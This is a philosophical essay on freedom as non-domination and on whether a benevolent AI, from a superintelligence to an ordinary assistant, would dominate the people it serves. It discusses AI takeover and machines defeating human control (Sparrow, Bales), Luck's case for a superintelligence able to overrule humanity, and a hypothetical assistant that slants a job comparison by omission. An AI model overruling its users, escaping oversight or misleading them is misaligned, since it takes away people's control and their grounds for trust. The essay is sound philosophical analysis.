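# Freedom as non-domination and the power of benevolent AI to shape human choices

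## Freedom as non-domination

In political philosophy, republicanism is a tradition of thought about freedom and government that runs from ancient Rome, through the English, American and French revolutions, to a group of present-day academics. It is unrelated to any political party of that name. Republicans hold that a person is free only if nobody else has uncontrolled power over their choices, and that such power takes away freedom even if its holder never uses it. They call subjection to such power domination, so they define freedom as non-domination.

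The idea bears on artificial intelligence because people now consult AI assistants before making decisions, and the companies that train those assistants can change how they behave. If an assistant could shift its users' decisions at will but never did, the users would have lost no freedom on the most familiar account, but they might have lost a good deal of it on the republican account.

### Negative liberty and the benevolent slaveholder

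Isaiah Berlin gave the standard statement of the familiar account in an Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He said people have negative liberty to the degree that no one else interferes with what they do. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air, or cannot read because he is blind, by contrast, lacks an ability, and Berlin thought it would be eccentric to call him coerced. Berlin also compared a person's options to doors, with negative liberty depending on how many are open, including those the person doesn't want to go through.

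Berlin himself concluded that negative liberty is compatible with some kinds of autocracy, because it depends on how far control extends and hardly at all on who exercises it. A "liberal-minded despot" who mostly leaves his subjects alone gives them a lot of it, possibly more than a meddlesome democracy would. Berlin regarded the wish to have a say in who governs as separate, and placed it under his second concept, positive liberty, which starts from the ideal of being one's own master.

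Republicans object to the despot, and their standard illustration is a slaveholder who is kind, or merely lazy, and never gives the woman he has enslaved an order. She works at a trade she likes, marries the man she prefers and comes and goes as she pleases. If only actual interference reduces freedom, she is as free as her neighbours in those choices. Republicans reply that she is unfree in all of them because she makes each one with his permission. He could forbid the marriage tomorrow, and she would have no recourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) summarises the view as holding that the evil of the owner's power lies in his capacity to interfere, whether or not he is willing to.

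Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher who worked out much of the modern theory, makes the same point with Berlin's own metaphor. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he supposes that all the doors are open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion. The person walks through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her, so he is ultimately in charge. For Pettit, a free choice requires open doors and no doorkeeper. His present-day examples of doorkeepers are a husband whose society gives him powers that his wife lacks and an employer who may dismiss staff at will. Either may be thoroughly decent and even wish he did not have the power.

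### The history of the idea

Quentin Skinner, the historian who did most to recover the republican tradition, traces its example of the enslaved person to Roman law in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, a 2002 essay in the London Review of Books. The *Digest*, a compilation of that law, divides all people into the free and the enslaved, and defines slavery as subjection to someone else's dominion. A free citizen is therefore someone under nobody's dominion or, in the historian Livy's phrase, someone in their own power. The word "domination" comes from *dominus*, the Latin word for the owner.

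In the 1640s the English Parliament's supporters used this definition against Charles I. Henry Parker argued in 1642 that if the king could veto any law, the people held their lives and liberties merely at his discretion, which was slavery. Skinner finds hardly any explicit statement of the rival view, that liberty is only the absence of external impediments, before Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* of 1651, and he thinks Hobbes wrote it to discredit the Parliamentarians. Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians later adopted Hobbes's view and passed it down to Berlin. According to *What does it mean to be free?*, Queen Mary University of London's notice of Skinner's 2025 book *Liberty as Independence*, Skinner dates the older ideal's defeat to the eighteenth century and blames the opponents of radical democratic movements. The present revival, often called neorepublicanism, grew out of Skinner's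 historical work and Pettit's political theory, and both developed it largely as a correction to Berlin.

### What counts as domination

Pettit published his best-known definition of domination in 1997. Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), calls it seminal and quotes its three parts. One party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has (1) a capacity to interfere, (2) "on an arbitrary basis", (3) in certain choices open to the other. Pettit has since refined all three parts, most recently in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026.

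Interference comes first. Pettit treats a choice as a set of options, only one of which a person can take. Consider an employee who is deciding, during an election campaign, whether to speak for the government, speak against it or say nothing. Her employer can interfere with that choice in several ways:

- He removes an option if he makes it unavailable, whether by force or by something subtler such as control of an agenda. He might strike her item from the staff meeting at which she meant to speak.
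- He replaces an option if he attaches a cost to it that matters to her. "Criticise the government" becomes "criticise the government and lose your job", which is a different thing to choose.
- He misrepresents an option if he deceives her about it or manipulates how she perceives or understands it, for instance by telling her, falsely, that the law bars employees from campaigning.
- He can also credibly threaten to do any of these.

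A bonus for keeping quiet would not ordinarily belong on the list. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit reasons that a reward she can turn down leaves her existing options unchanged and adds a new one, whereas a "reward" she could not refuse would reduce her freedom just as a penalty would. Some philosophers, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, would find his list too broad, because they count only the removal of an option.

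An agent dominates someone when it can interfere with their choice at will, or more or less at will. The agent may be one person or an organised body such as a company or a state. If an employer can dismiss an employee for speaking out but indulgently lets her say what she likes, she has what Pettit calls latitude but still lacks liberty.

On Pettit's account, the employee can be dominated without knowing it. If she learns only years later that her employer could have ruined her, she lacked full freedom all along. The employer, however, must know that he has the means to interfere. Otherwise he cannot use them at will, and Pettit concludes that he does not yet have a power of interference in the full sense. Skinner puts more emphasis on the dominated person's awareness. In the London Review of Books, he presents seventeenth-century writers as holding that merely being aware of living under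 someone's discretion is enough to limit a person's liberty.

### Why "arbitrary" means "uncontrolled"

Pettit calls a power arbitrary if its holder can use it or withhold it as he likes, unchecked by the people subject to it. Readers have misunderstood the second part of his 1997 definition because in everyday English an arbitrary decision is a capricious or unreasonable one. In his later books Pettit changed the word to "uncontrolled", which is harder to misread. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, he distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked power to interfere, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a judgement on the interference itself. Readers who confuse the two conclude, wrongly in his view, that the republican definition of freedom includes a moral verdict.

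An employer who dismisses only dishonest staff may act reasonably every time and still hold uncontrolled power, if only his own judgement keeps him from dismissing the others. Conversely, a town council may pass a foolish parking rule under procedures that the residents effectively control, in which case the interference is unreasonable but the power behind it is not arbitrary. Power can also be arbitrary without causing harm, since a benevolent slaveholder may do none.

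An external check would change the employee's position. This is a constraint on the employer's power that does not depend on his goodwill, such as a law against unfair dismissal or a union that can call a strike. Philosophers disagree about what makes a check sufficient, and some would judge it by whether the person with power has to consider the interests of the people subject to that power.

Since interference and domination are different things, either can occur without the other.

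| | Without domination | With domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Without interference** | A tenant paints her kitchen yellow. Her lease gives the landlord no say in it. | An employer who may dismiss staff at will lets them say what they like at election time. |
| **With interference** | Drivers have to keep to a speed limit, under a law that citizens can contest in court and change through elections. | The same employer dismisses a worker for criticising the government. |

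Berlin and the republicans disagree about two of these cells. For Berlin, the indulgent employer's staff are free in their choice of words, and the drivers have lost some liberty, perhaps for good reason. Bentham held that every coercive law, as far as it goes, takes liberty away. Republicans reverse both judgements. The speed limit penalises fast driving, and Pettit counts that as interference like any other. But if citizens share control of the lawmakers on equal terms, the law does not place a driver at the mercy of anyone's will. Similarly, a man who gives a friend his car keys for the evening, and can have them back whenever he asks, meets an obstacle that he controls. Pettit still allows that interference can matter, for example when comparing two regimes that do equally well on domination.

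Domination also comes in degrees, as the words "to the extent that" in the 1997 definition imply. A mugger has power over his victim by luck and for a few minutes, while a husband whose power over his wife rests on law and custom may have it for life. Powers also differ in the kinds of interference they permit and in how difficult or risky they are to use. Pettit adds a psychological factor, which is how agreeable the holder finds interfering. These factors are hard to combine, and he concedes that judging how free someone is in a single choice is much harder on his view than on one where only outright prevention counts.

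### The robustness requirement

Pettit reaches the republican position in two steps, the first of which Berlin also took. Hobbes had held that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he has a will to do. Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin therefore required that the options a person does not want be open as well as the one he does, so that his freedom does not depend on what he happens to prefer.

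The second step, the robustness requirement, is that a free choice must also survive a change in other people's wishes. In Pettit's sense, the employee is free to speak if she can speak or keep quiet, whatever she prefers and whatever anyone else wants her to do. The enslaved woman with the kindly owner meets the first condition but fails the second, because she would lose her options as soon as he changed his mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, people need protection from interference both in the actual world, where others do not wish to interfere, and in possible worlds where they do.

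Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do now from what someone might become able to do. Without this distinction, the requirement could look impossible to meet, since one can always imagine someone acquiring the power to do almost anything. An employer who can dismiss an employee today has actual power over her, and so dominates her. The firm might also one day be sold to a tyrant, or her colleagues might band together against her, but until something like that happens these are only risks of domination, and she should worry about them in proportion to their probability. By contrast, Pettit holds that she has a complaint about an actual power even if its use is very improbable, though the philosopher Niko Kolodny, among others, disputes this.

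### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

The third part of the definition limits domination to "certain choices". Almost everyone has some unchecked power over someone in small matters, as a host does over the music at dinner. Pettit allows that any domination of a choice may be bad to some degree. It becomes domination of the person, the condition republicans chiefly care about, when it extends to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society. His examples include thought and religion, speech, association, movement, owning and trading property, and changing one's job.

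In the 2024 chapter, Pettit sets two conditions for the list of basic liberties. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever one wants or to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. The liberty must also keep its appeal when many people use it. A liberty to address an assembled audience at any moment fails this second condition, because nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else in the hall was speaking too. Law and custom therefore have to shape the basic liberties before they can protect them, as rules of debate do by having people speak in turn. The list also varies with culture and technology, so a Roman citizen expected different liberties from those that people in a modern society would claim.

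Pettit's standard for how much protection is enough is the eyeball test. People have adequate security in their basic liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that comes from another's power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether there is good reason for fear or deference, a timid person who cringes before people who can do nothing to him is still free, while an enslaved woman brave enough to stare down her owner is still unfree. Deference from another motive, such as a wish for someone's affection or patronage, does not count against freedom.

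The standard doesn't require complete protection from interference. Some penalties are too trivial to protect against, and Pettit thinks that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. People also don't have to be equally rich. Some may travel by private plane while others take the bus, so long as both can travel securely. Still, he expects the test to require a good deal of redistribution, because people who are hungry, homeless or in urgent need of medical care may have to accept help on whatever terms others offer. They would then have reason to be careful around their benefactors, however generous those benefactors had been. The employee who can lose her job for her opinions has the same reason to watch her words, even around a tolerant employer, but she would have much less reason to do so if a tribunal could give her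 the job back.

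## The argument that a benevolent AI would still dominate

A tribunal can restrain an employer because the state behind it is stronger than the employer. Robert Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), considers an AI that no state could restrain. He argues that people living alongside it would be unfree even if it were devoted to their welfare, just as an enslaved woman is unfree under a kind owner.

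### Humans as pets

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, takes his central image from Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence. In 1970 Minsky predicted that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak liked the idea, saying in 2015 that he wanted humans to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time.

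Sparrow's argument concerns a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. One could arrive quickly if a machine slightly cleverer than its designers built another slightly cleverer than itself, and so on. Many people who fear this outcome have focused on making the machine friendly, so that it would care about human interests and continue to do so. Sparrow assumes only that a superintelligence might be coming, and asks whether a friendly one would be good news.

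Sparrow's argument has three premises. The first is that domination, as Pettit defined it in 1997, makes people unfree. The second is that a superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere in people's choices, since it could outwit anyone who stood in its way. The third is that it would hold this capacity on an arbitrary basis, because nothing would force it to take account of what people judge their interests to be. If all three are true, the machine would dominate everyone. None of the premises depends on whether the machine is kind, and Sparrow thinks its kindness makes no difference. People would still be able to act as they chose only while the machine allowed it.

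Defenders of friendly AI will want to deny the third premise. They might say that a friendly machine would interfere only when this was good for people, so its power would follow their interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. On the 1997 definition, power stops being arbitrary when its holder has to follow people's interests, but a friendly AI would follow them because it wanted to. Pettit's test is whether people can effectively contest a decision that they think fails to serve them. Sparrow infers that power used for our good leaves us free only if we could resist it.

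An AI could ask people what they wanted before it did anything, and then act on the answer. Sparrow finds a proposal of this kind in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and compares it to an executive that carries out decisions without making them. He sees some merit in the proposal, but argues that a government in a free country is answerable to its citizens in two ways. It has to justify its actions in terms they accept, and if it fails to convince them they can check its power, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence that consulted people would satisfy only the first condition. Like a king who held a referendum on every question and always obeyed the result, it could stop consulting people without consequences.

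Here Sparrow relies on his opponents' claim that a superintelligent machine could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which he calls an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence. Someone who thinks that people could always switch the machine off can reject his third premise. But that person also has less reason to care whether the machine is friendly, because the Friendly AI problem seemed urgent only on the assumption that nobody could stop an unfriendly one. So the argument is most effective against the people Sparrow is addressing, who already believe that the machine's power would be total.

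### "Would not" and "could not"

The last objection Sparrow considers, and the hardest for him, concerns an AI that is certain never to act against humanity, which is the only kind some writers will call friendly. Since nobody could constrain a superintelligence from outside, the certainty would have to come from its own motives. It would have to want to serve people from the start and never want to change that. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican intuitions and of our understanding of free will and possibility. He still argues that the AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to and only its motives would keep them safe.

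In Sparrow's view, people would be free only if the machine *could not* act against them, rather than merely *would not*. Its design would presumably have to make it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that people can have such a machine. He finds it unclear whether something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent, and hence whether it would be genuinely intelligent. Even if the limits are possible, people probably could not impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because people's own ideas of what is good for them might diverge from the idea built into the machine. He therefore sees a deep tension between an AI's freedom and ours, and concludes that anyone who expects a superintelligence should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

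Sparrow counts a reliably friendly AI as dominating because it could harm people if it wanted to. The same is true of an AI that cannot want to harm people, so the distinction between the two is less clear than it looks. Both have the power to do harm, and they differ only in whether they could ever want to. A republican has to explain why being unable to want to harm people should matter when merely not wanting to does not. Pettit has offered part of an explanation.

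### Self-restraint, phobias and trained-in values

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit discusses a powerful person who has come to believe that interfering would be wrong. Thomas Simpson quotes the passage in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Pettit holds that such a person may still interfere, out of weakness of will or malice, and that only external checks can contain the domination. A check might remove the option of interfering, replace it with a more burdensome one, or put it "cognitively off the menu". Later in the book, Pettit writes that freedom requires independence of other people's will, "even the goodwill of others". Simpson also points to a 2008 essay in which Pettit stated the condition slightly differently, allowing that an internal check can be enough if it disables the powerful person, as a phobia does.

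Simpson illustrates the rule about goodwill with a drinks cabinet. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key and makes her promise not to return it until at least 24 hours after he asks for it. If she makes him wait because he told her to, he controls the obstacle and she does not dominate him. But she dominates him if she makes him wait because she has decided it would be good for him, even though she means well and he waits just as long.

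Simpson then argues that, by this standard, nobody who lives among other people could ever be free. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Frank Lovett and Philip Pettit reject that conclusion but accept the requirement that an ability to interfere must be under external control.

The requirement matters for AI because developers try to make their systems safe largely by giving them good values. For example, they train an assistant until it reliably gives honest answers and declines to deceive people. Whether the result is goodwill or a disability, in Pettit's terms, depends on what the training does to the assistant's ability to deceive. Someone with a phobia of flying can decide to board a plane, badly want to, and find at the gate that he can't, because the phobia overrides his will. A truthful person's honesty is part of her will, so she could still lie if she changed her mind.

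By this test, most values trained into an AI count as goodwill. An assistant that never lies to its users may still be able to write a convincing speech for a liar in a novel, and if it can, it still has the skill to deceive. That skill would be hard to remove, because explaining something clearly takes much the same abilities as explaining it misleadingly. A system too crude to mislead anyone would satisfy Pettit's exception but would be of little use as an adviser.

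A harder case is an assistant trained so thoroughly that it never considers deceiving a user, which seems to put deception "cognitively off the menu". Simpson's discussion of moral conviction suggests that such an assistant would still have the power to deceive. He imagines a village in India where upper-caste residents would once have attacked a Dalit (a member of the group once called Untouchables) for taking water from the shared well. Every villager now believes in the dignity of each person, and a Dalit man pumps water without a thought of danger. Only the villagers' convictions protect him, and Simpson argues that these convictions do not make anyone unable to attack him. It would be no easier or harder for the villagers to abandon their convictions than for a slaveholder to abandon his benevolence.

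Simpson takes this as a reason to give up Pettit's standard and accept that people's freedom depends partly on one another's virtue. Anyone who keeps the standard has to treat an assistant's trained-in values the same way as the villagers' convictions. The best argument for an exception would be that an AI could never abandon its values, whereas the villagers might abandon theirs. Such an assistant would be close to Sparrow's machine that cannot want to do harm. Its inability to do harm would still not be quite like a phobia, which stops a person from acting on a wish, because the assistant would never have the wish. Pettit's one example doesn't settle whether that is enough for an exception.

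Even a true inability to deceive would protect users only from the current version of the assistant, since the developer could restore the ability by retraining it. Good values may still make interference very unlikely, and users have good reason to want them. Pettit claims only that such values cannot provide the kind of security that freedom requires.

Other AI systems might provide an external check on a benevolent AI. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, discusses Sparrow's point that machines could dominate people merely by being able to control them. He finds this plausible if AI systems become capable and numerous enough and run crucial military and economic systems, though he focuses on cases in which they actively use their power. In a note he mentions a possible exception. If only some of the systems cared about human flourishing, those systems might build institutions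 that limit what any AI system could do to humans.

Republican theorists would disagree about whether humans protected by such institutions were free. According to Lovett and Pettit, some hold that people must themselves control the power over them, directly or indirectly. Others accept control by third parties who make common cause with them, or by suitable legal constraints. On the stricter view, these humans would still be dominated, though by several powers that monitored one another.

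### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck, in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), thinks that a friendly superintelligence probably would dominate us, and asks whether this would be so bad. The answer matters because, if Sparrow's argument works, superintelligence is like a flight whose best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few traumatic days. Passengers would refuse to board such a flight without even asking about the odds, whereas they accept the risk of a crash on an ordinary flight because the best outcome is a safe arrival and the odds are good.

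Luck begins by testing whether the argument proves too much. As he reconstructs it, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God. To avoid disputes between religions, he borrows a minimal conception from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of any irrational influence. Such a being would know the best thing to do and would always do it, so it would be perfectly good. The argument would apply even if this being never intervened in the world, because the argument requires only that it could.

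Each of Sparrow's answers to the defenders of friendly AI then seems to apply to God. God would interfere only from good motives, but so would the benevolent dictator, and Pettit himself treats paternalism, which puts one's own view of another person's interests in place of theirs, as a clear example of domination. God might consult people first, but they could never overthrow God or look God in the eye as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble many people, including some who don't believe in God but wish that God existed.

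The comparison weakens Sparrow's claim about agency. Swinburne's God cannot have an immoral or irrational desire, yet philosophers do not usually conclude that God is not an agent. Luck adds that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and we are agents too. So a machine that could not want to harm people might also be an agent. Sparrow would still have his other two reasons for doubt: nobody could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and trying to do so would be dangerous.

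The comparison is less decisive as an objection to the whole argument. A consistent republican could agree that an all-powerful God would dominate everyone, and could regret God's existence if there were such a God. Luck suggests that Pettit might resist this, because Pettit once remarked that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he recommended. But Luck concedes that the remark may be rhetorical emphasis on how hard it is for humans to hold power well.

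Luck's own solution is to revise the first premise, that we should want to be free. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, humanity develops a friendly superintelligence and uses it to create technologies that transform human life. Despite the machine's efforts, these technologies make people decadent, and people begin to fear the rest of the galaxy. To protect their life of luxury, they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

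In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates sentient life everywhere. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack. Only the second machine dominates people in Sparrow's sense. Luck still judges the second future better, all things considered, and the second machine the better AI.

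He concludes that we should want to be optimally rather than maximally free, which means as free as we can be while something can still overrule us for the right reasons. This would not justify interference with every wrong, because interference itself takes away freedom. Stopping a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly would not be worth the loss of the parent's freedom, but stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette would be.

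The two futures make a good case for overruling people who are about to commit an atrocity, but a weaker one for a power that nobody controls. Republicans think the police can stop the parent with the cigarette without dominating him, provided citizens share control of the law the police enforce. Luck blocks this answer by supposing that all of humanity is corrupt, so that no institution under human control would call off the attack. But the aliens' freedom is then at stake too, and a republican could prefer the second future because it arguably contains less domination overall. Luck also stipulates that the machine intervenes rightly, whereas people who lived under it could only hope that it would. And since the attack has victims, the example does not show whether anyone should have such power over choices that wrong nobody.

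Luck takes a more ordinary example from Anca Gheaus, who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020) that adults cannot bring up children well without dominating them to some degree. Young children can neither consent to adults' power nor control it, so Gheaus calls the power dominating if its holder can use it against the child's interests with impunity. The state could reduce this domination by monitoring every decision at home, but she thinks constant monitoring would destroy the intimacy children need with affectionate adults who share their lives. Children therefore have an interest in being brought up by people with some dominating power over them, but not in those people using it.

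Luck concludes from this that domination is sometimes permissible. He accepts that adults lack the vulnerability that may justify parents' power over children. Gheaus gives him less support in another respect, because she regards even justified domination as regrettable and wants to minimise it. She would have parents lose the right to exclude other adults from a child's life unless the exclusion was for the child's sake. Every child would attend day care from early on and have a kind of godparent to turn to if care at home failed. She reasons that a child with several independent carers is less at the mercy of any one of them. A single superintelligence with power over all of humanity would hold the kind of monopoly she wants to break up.

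Luck concedes that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence, but denies that the loss would necessarily be bad. He would accept it if the machine left people as much freedom as it could while remaining able to step in for the right reasons, though he is not particularly confident that any machine would do so. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants people to recognise the prospect as a threat. They disagree mainly about whether there is anything to regret when a perfectly good master takes charge, and Gheaus is closer to Sparrow on this.

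### The argument applied to an ordinary assistant

Sparrow mentions only in passing the power that technology companies already have. He suspects that people who write about friendly AI find negative liberty convenient because some of the organisations that fund them have vast power over those who use their products. This suspicion does not affect whether his argument is sound, but it raises the question of whether a similar argument applies to the AI assistants that people consult now, without assuming that they are all-powerful.

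Ana is a nurse with two job offers, one from a hospital in her town and a better-paid one from a private clinic 90 minutes away. She gives an AI assistant both letters and asks it to compare them. It sets out the pay, hours, pensions and travel time, and points out a clause in the clinic's contract that would make her repay her training costs if she left within two years. The comparison is fair, and after reading it Ana takes the hospital job.

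Suppose, however, that the assistant could have tilted her either way. If it had left out the repayment clause and exaggerated the hospital's staff shortages, she would have taken the job at the clinic and thought the decision entirely her own. A republican could then argue as follows:

1. If someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's choice, that person is less free in the choice, whether or not anyone uses the power.
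2. Some ways of steering a person's choice are interference.
3. The assistant or its developer has the capacity to steer Ana's choice in one of those ways.
4. Ana does not control that capacity.

Ana was therefore less free in choosing between the jobs than if nobody had had this power over her, even though the assistant treated her fairly.

The first premise is the general republican claim about the slaveholder and the doorkeeper. Pettit calls an unused power like the doorkeeper's "standby" control, and according to this argument the assistant has such control over Ana's decision. Her choice is also important, since Pettit counts changing jobs among the basic liberties.

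The second premise requires only that some steering counts as interference. An assistant of this kind cannot dismiss Ana, fine her or withdraw either offer. Of the kinds of interference on Pettit's list, the obvious one open to it is misrepresentation. But much steering doesn't misrepresent anything. For example, the assistant might change Ana's mind by reminding her that she had hated her last commute.

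Whether the third premise is true depends on how far an assistant can sway people's choices. If Ana would have noticed that a comparison was slanted, or ignored it, the assistant had less power over her than the example implies. The words "or its developer" leave open whether the assistant or the developer holds the power, and whether an AI is the kind of thing that can dominate anyone.

The fourth premise can be true even though the assistant will comply if Ana tells it to be fair. If it complies only because of its good values, or because of a policy that the developer could change tomorrow, she is in the same position as the people whom the superintelligence politely consulted. That would change if something outside the company, such as a law with effective enforcement, prevented the assistant from misleading her.

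Ana may still have been right to use the assistant, even if all four premises are true. Pettit holds that a person who is incapable of taking an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice, and help with two long contracts may make Ana better able to choose. She might gain more in understanding than she loses in freedom. Still, she would have reason to prefer the same help without anyone having uncontrolled power over her decision.

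Sparrow's superintelligence could do anything to anyone, including kill them, whereas Ana's assistant can at most mislead her about the matters she brings to it. Sparrow expects humans to work at pleasing the superintelligence, as cats and dogs work at pleasing their owners, but Ana has no need to flatter an assistant. She can also stop using it and read the contracts herself, ask a colleague at the hospital or try another company's product, whereas people under a superintelligence would have no alternative. Gheaus thinks that adults' ability to leave a relationship makes some domination within it less objectionable, and the same reasoning should apply to Ana and her assistant.

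Ana's freedom to leave counts for less if she cannot tell when she ought to. An employee fired for speaking out knows that her employer has interfered, but a slanted comparison can look exactly like a fair one, so Ana might stay with an assistant that misled her and recommend it to her friends. Switching to another company's assistant would not help much either if that company had the same power over its users.

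Luck's reply is also harder to use to defend the assistant. He defends domination by an agent that intervenes only when it is right to, and he has in mind a being whose knowledge and goodness equal God's or come close. Nobody thinks a present-day assistant or the company behind it has either. In his two futures, the machine needs its power to prevent a great wrong, but neither of Ana's jobs would wrong anyone, so the assistant has no wrong to prevent. Anyone defending its power over her would have to reject one of the four premises or argue that she could not get comparable help without it.

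Sparrow thinks nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, so he recommends that people reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Courts, regulators and competitors can constrain an ordinary developer. People might therefore be able to make the fourth premise false by putting the developer's power under some form of control, while Ana keeps using the assistant.

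## Whether a power that is never used reduces freedom

If a power doesn't reduce a person's freedom until someone uses it, Ana's freedom is no reason to put the developer's power under control. According to the first premise of the argument, she loses some freedom as soon as the developer has the power. Many people agree with republicans about the slaveholder and the doorkeeper, but they may do so for different reasons, some of which would not apply to an AI assistant.

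### Adaptation and ingratiation

Pettit's main argument for the premise extends Berlin's objection that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit thinks Berlin's own view has an equally absurd consequence. Suppose an employer intends to dismiss anyone who criticises the government, and an employee laughs at his jokes and covers his weekend shifts until he likes her enough to let her say what she wants. If freedom is only the absence of interference, she has freed herself by winning his favour. Simpson quotes a 2011 article on Berlin in which Pettit denies that anyone can become free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Pettit argues that anyone who denies that the prisoner can free himself by adapting should also deny that the employee can free herself by ingratiation, and should conclude that she is unfree as long as her options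 depend on her employer's will.

Berlin could reply that the employee has gained an option, while the prisoner who learns to love his cell has changed only his own wishes and is still locked in. Because the employee changed her employer's mind, she can now criticise the government and keep her job.

She still had to flatter him and may have to continue, which is troubling. But defenders of negative liberty can count this as a loss of freedom without mentioning unused power, because she cannot both speak her mind and stop flattering him. So the ingratiation argument is strongest where people have to do something to keep the powerful friendly. Ana does nothing to keep her assistant honest. Pettit would say that her options still depend on the developer's will. It is absurd to think that people can win freedom by flattery, but that does not show that this dependence alone makes her less free.

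### Power and probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, the premise's best-known critics, hold that a power reduces freedom only through the probability that someone will use it. On their account, as Boccacci explains in *Domination and Freedom* (2023), a person is either free or not free to do something at any given moment, but her freedom to do it next year is a matter of probability because someone might stop her before then. Carter and Kramer also consider which actions she can perform together. A highwayman who demands "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either one but not both. A person's overall freedom is the range of combinations of actions open to her, weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent them.

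By this measure, even a kindly slaveholder usually reduces the enslaved woman's freedom. He might turn against her next year, and if some act would enrage him, she is not free both to do it and to escape punishment. Shnayderman (2012), in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, presents it as an empirical claim that people exposed to arbitrary power are more likely than others to suffer interference later and so, other things being equal, have less negative liberty now. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that nearly every real slaveholder reduces the freedom of the people he enslaves. But as Goldwater notes in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, they concede that on their view the enslaved person's unfreedom is contingent and depends on likelihoods. Pettit considers that an inadequate explanation.

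To see where the two theories agree and differ, suppose Ana can choose between two assistants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of tilting her choice between the hospital and the clinic. The first assistant's developer could slant any comparison. It wants to be fair but gives in to temptation once in every 1,000 comparisons. The second assistant's developer is less scrupulous and tries to slant one comparison in ten. An independent inspector, whom the developer can neither dismiss nor bribe, checks every comparison before it reaches the user and misses one slanted comparison in 100, so 1 in 1,000 comparisons still reaches the user slanted.

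| Chance of a slanted comparison | Developer restrained by goodwill | Developer restrained by an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| If the developer set out to slant every comparison | Certain | 1 in 100 |
| Next year, if there is a 1 in 100 chance of a new owner who would slant every comparison | About 11 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Pettit tests Ana's freedom by asking what would happen if the developer's wishes changed. With only goodwill to protect her, she would then get a slanted comparison every time, whereas the inspector would still stop 99 in 100 slanted comparisons. Carter and Kramer would weight a change of wishes by its probability. If there is some chance that a hostile owner will buy either company, they too would say that the inspected assistant leaves Ana freer. Both theories therefore usually favour the inspector in practice, since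 few people would expect a company's good intentions to survive every change of owner.

Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit if the figure of 1 in 1,000 already allows for every possible sale, bribe and change of heart. They must then say that Ana is equally free with either assistant. Pettit can still distinguish the assistants, because he treats an actual power to interfere as a ground for complaint apart from the risk that someone will use it. On his view, Ana has a much stronger complaint about the power behind the assistant that depends on goodwill, even though the risk is the same with both.

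Suppose next that the well-meaning developer improves and slants only one comparison in a million. By Carter and Kramer's measure, Ana is now freer with this developer's assistant than with the inspected one. Pettit would say that she still has a complaint against the developer. Most people in her position would probably choose this assistant if they could be sure of the figure, and a republican could consistently do the same, because freedom is only one of the things worth having. But Ana would find it hard to be sure, because she cannot see whether a comparison is slanted. An inspector's records would give her some evidence, whereas evidence of a developer's good intentions comes largely from the developer.

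*How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) discusses why liberal and republican definitions might produce the same judgements about freedom. They might describe the same thing in two ways, or they might describe different things that usually occur together. The example of the two assistants suggests that the things are different, since we can, at least in theory, vary the control while holding the probability fixed.

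Boccacci quotes an example from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin in which the probability of interference is zero. Sue can reach her flat only by lift, and Tania stands in front of the button. The country is in anarchy, so no law stops Tania from keeping Sue out, but she always steps aside. If Tania did not exist, Sue would have more republican freedom and the same negative liberty. Republicans think this shows that negative liberty leaves something out, but Carter and Kramer disagree. Simpson doubts that argument will settle the matter, since much depends on the wording. "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a description of someone under another's power, whereas "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like a reassurance.

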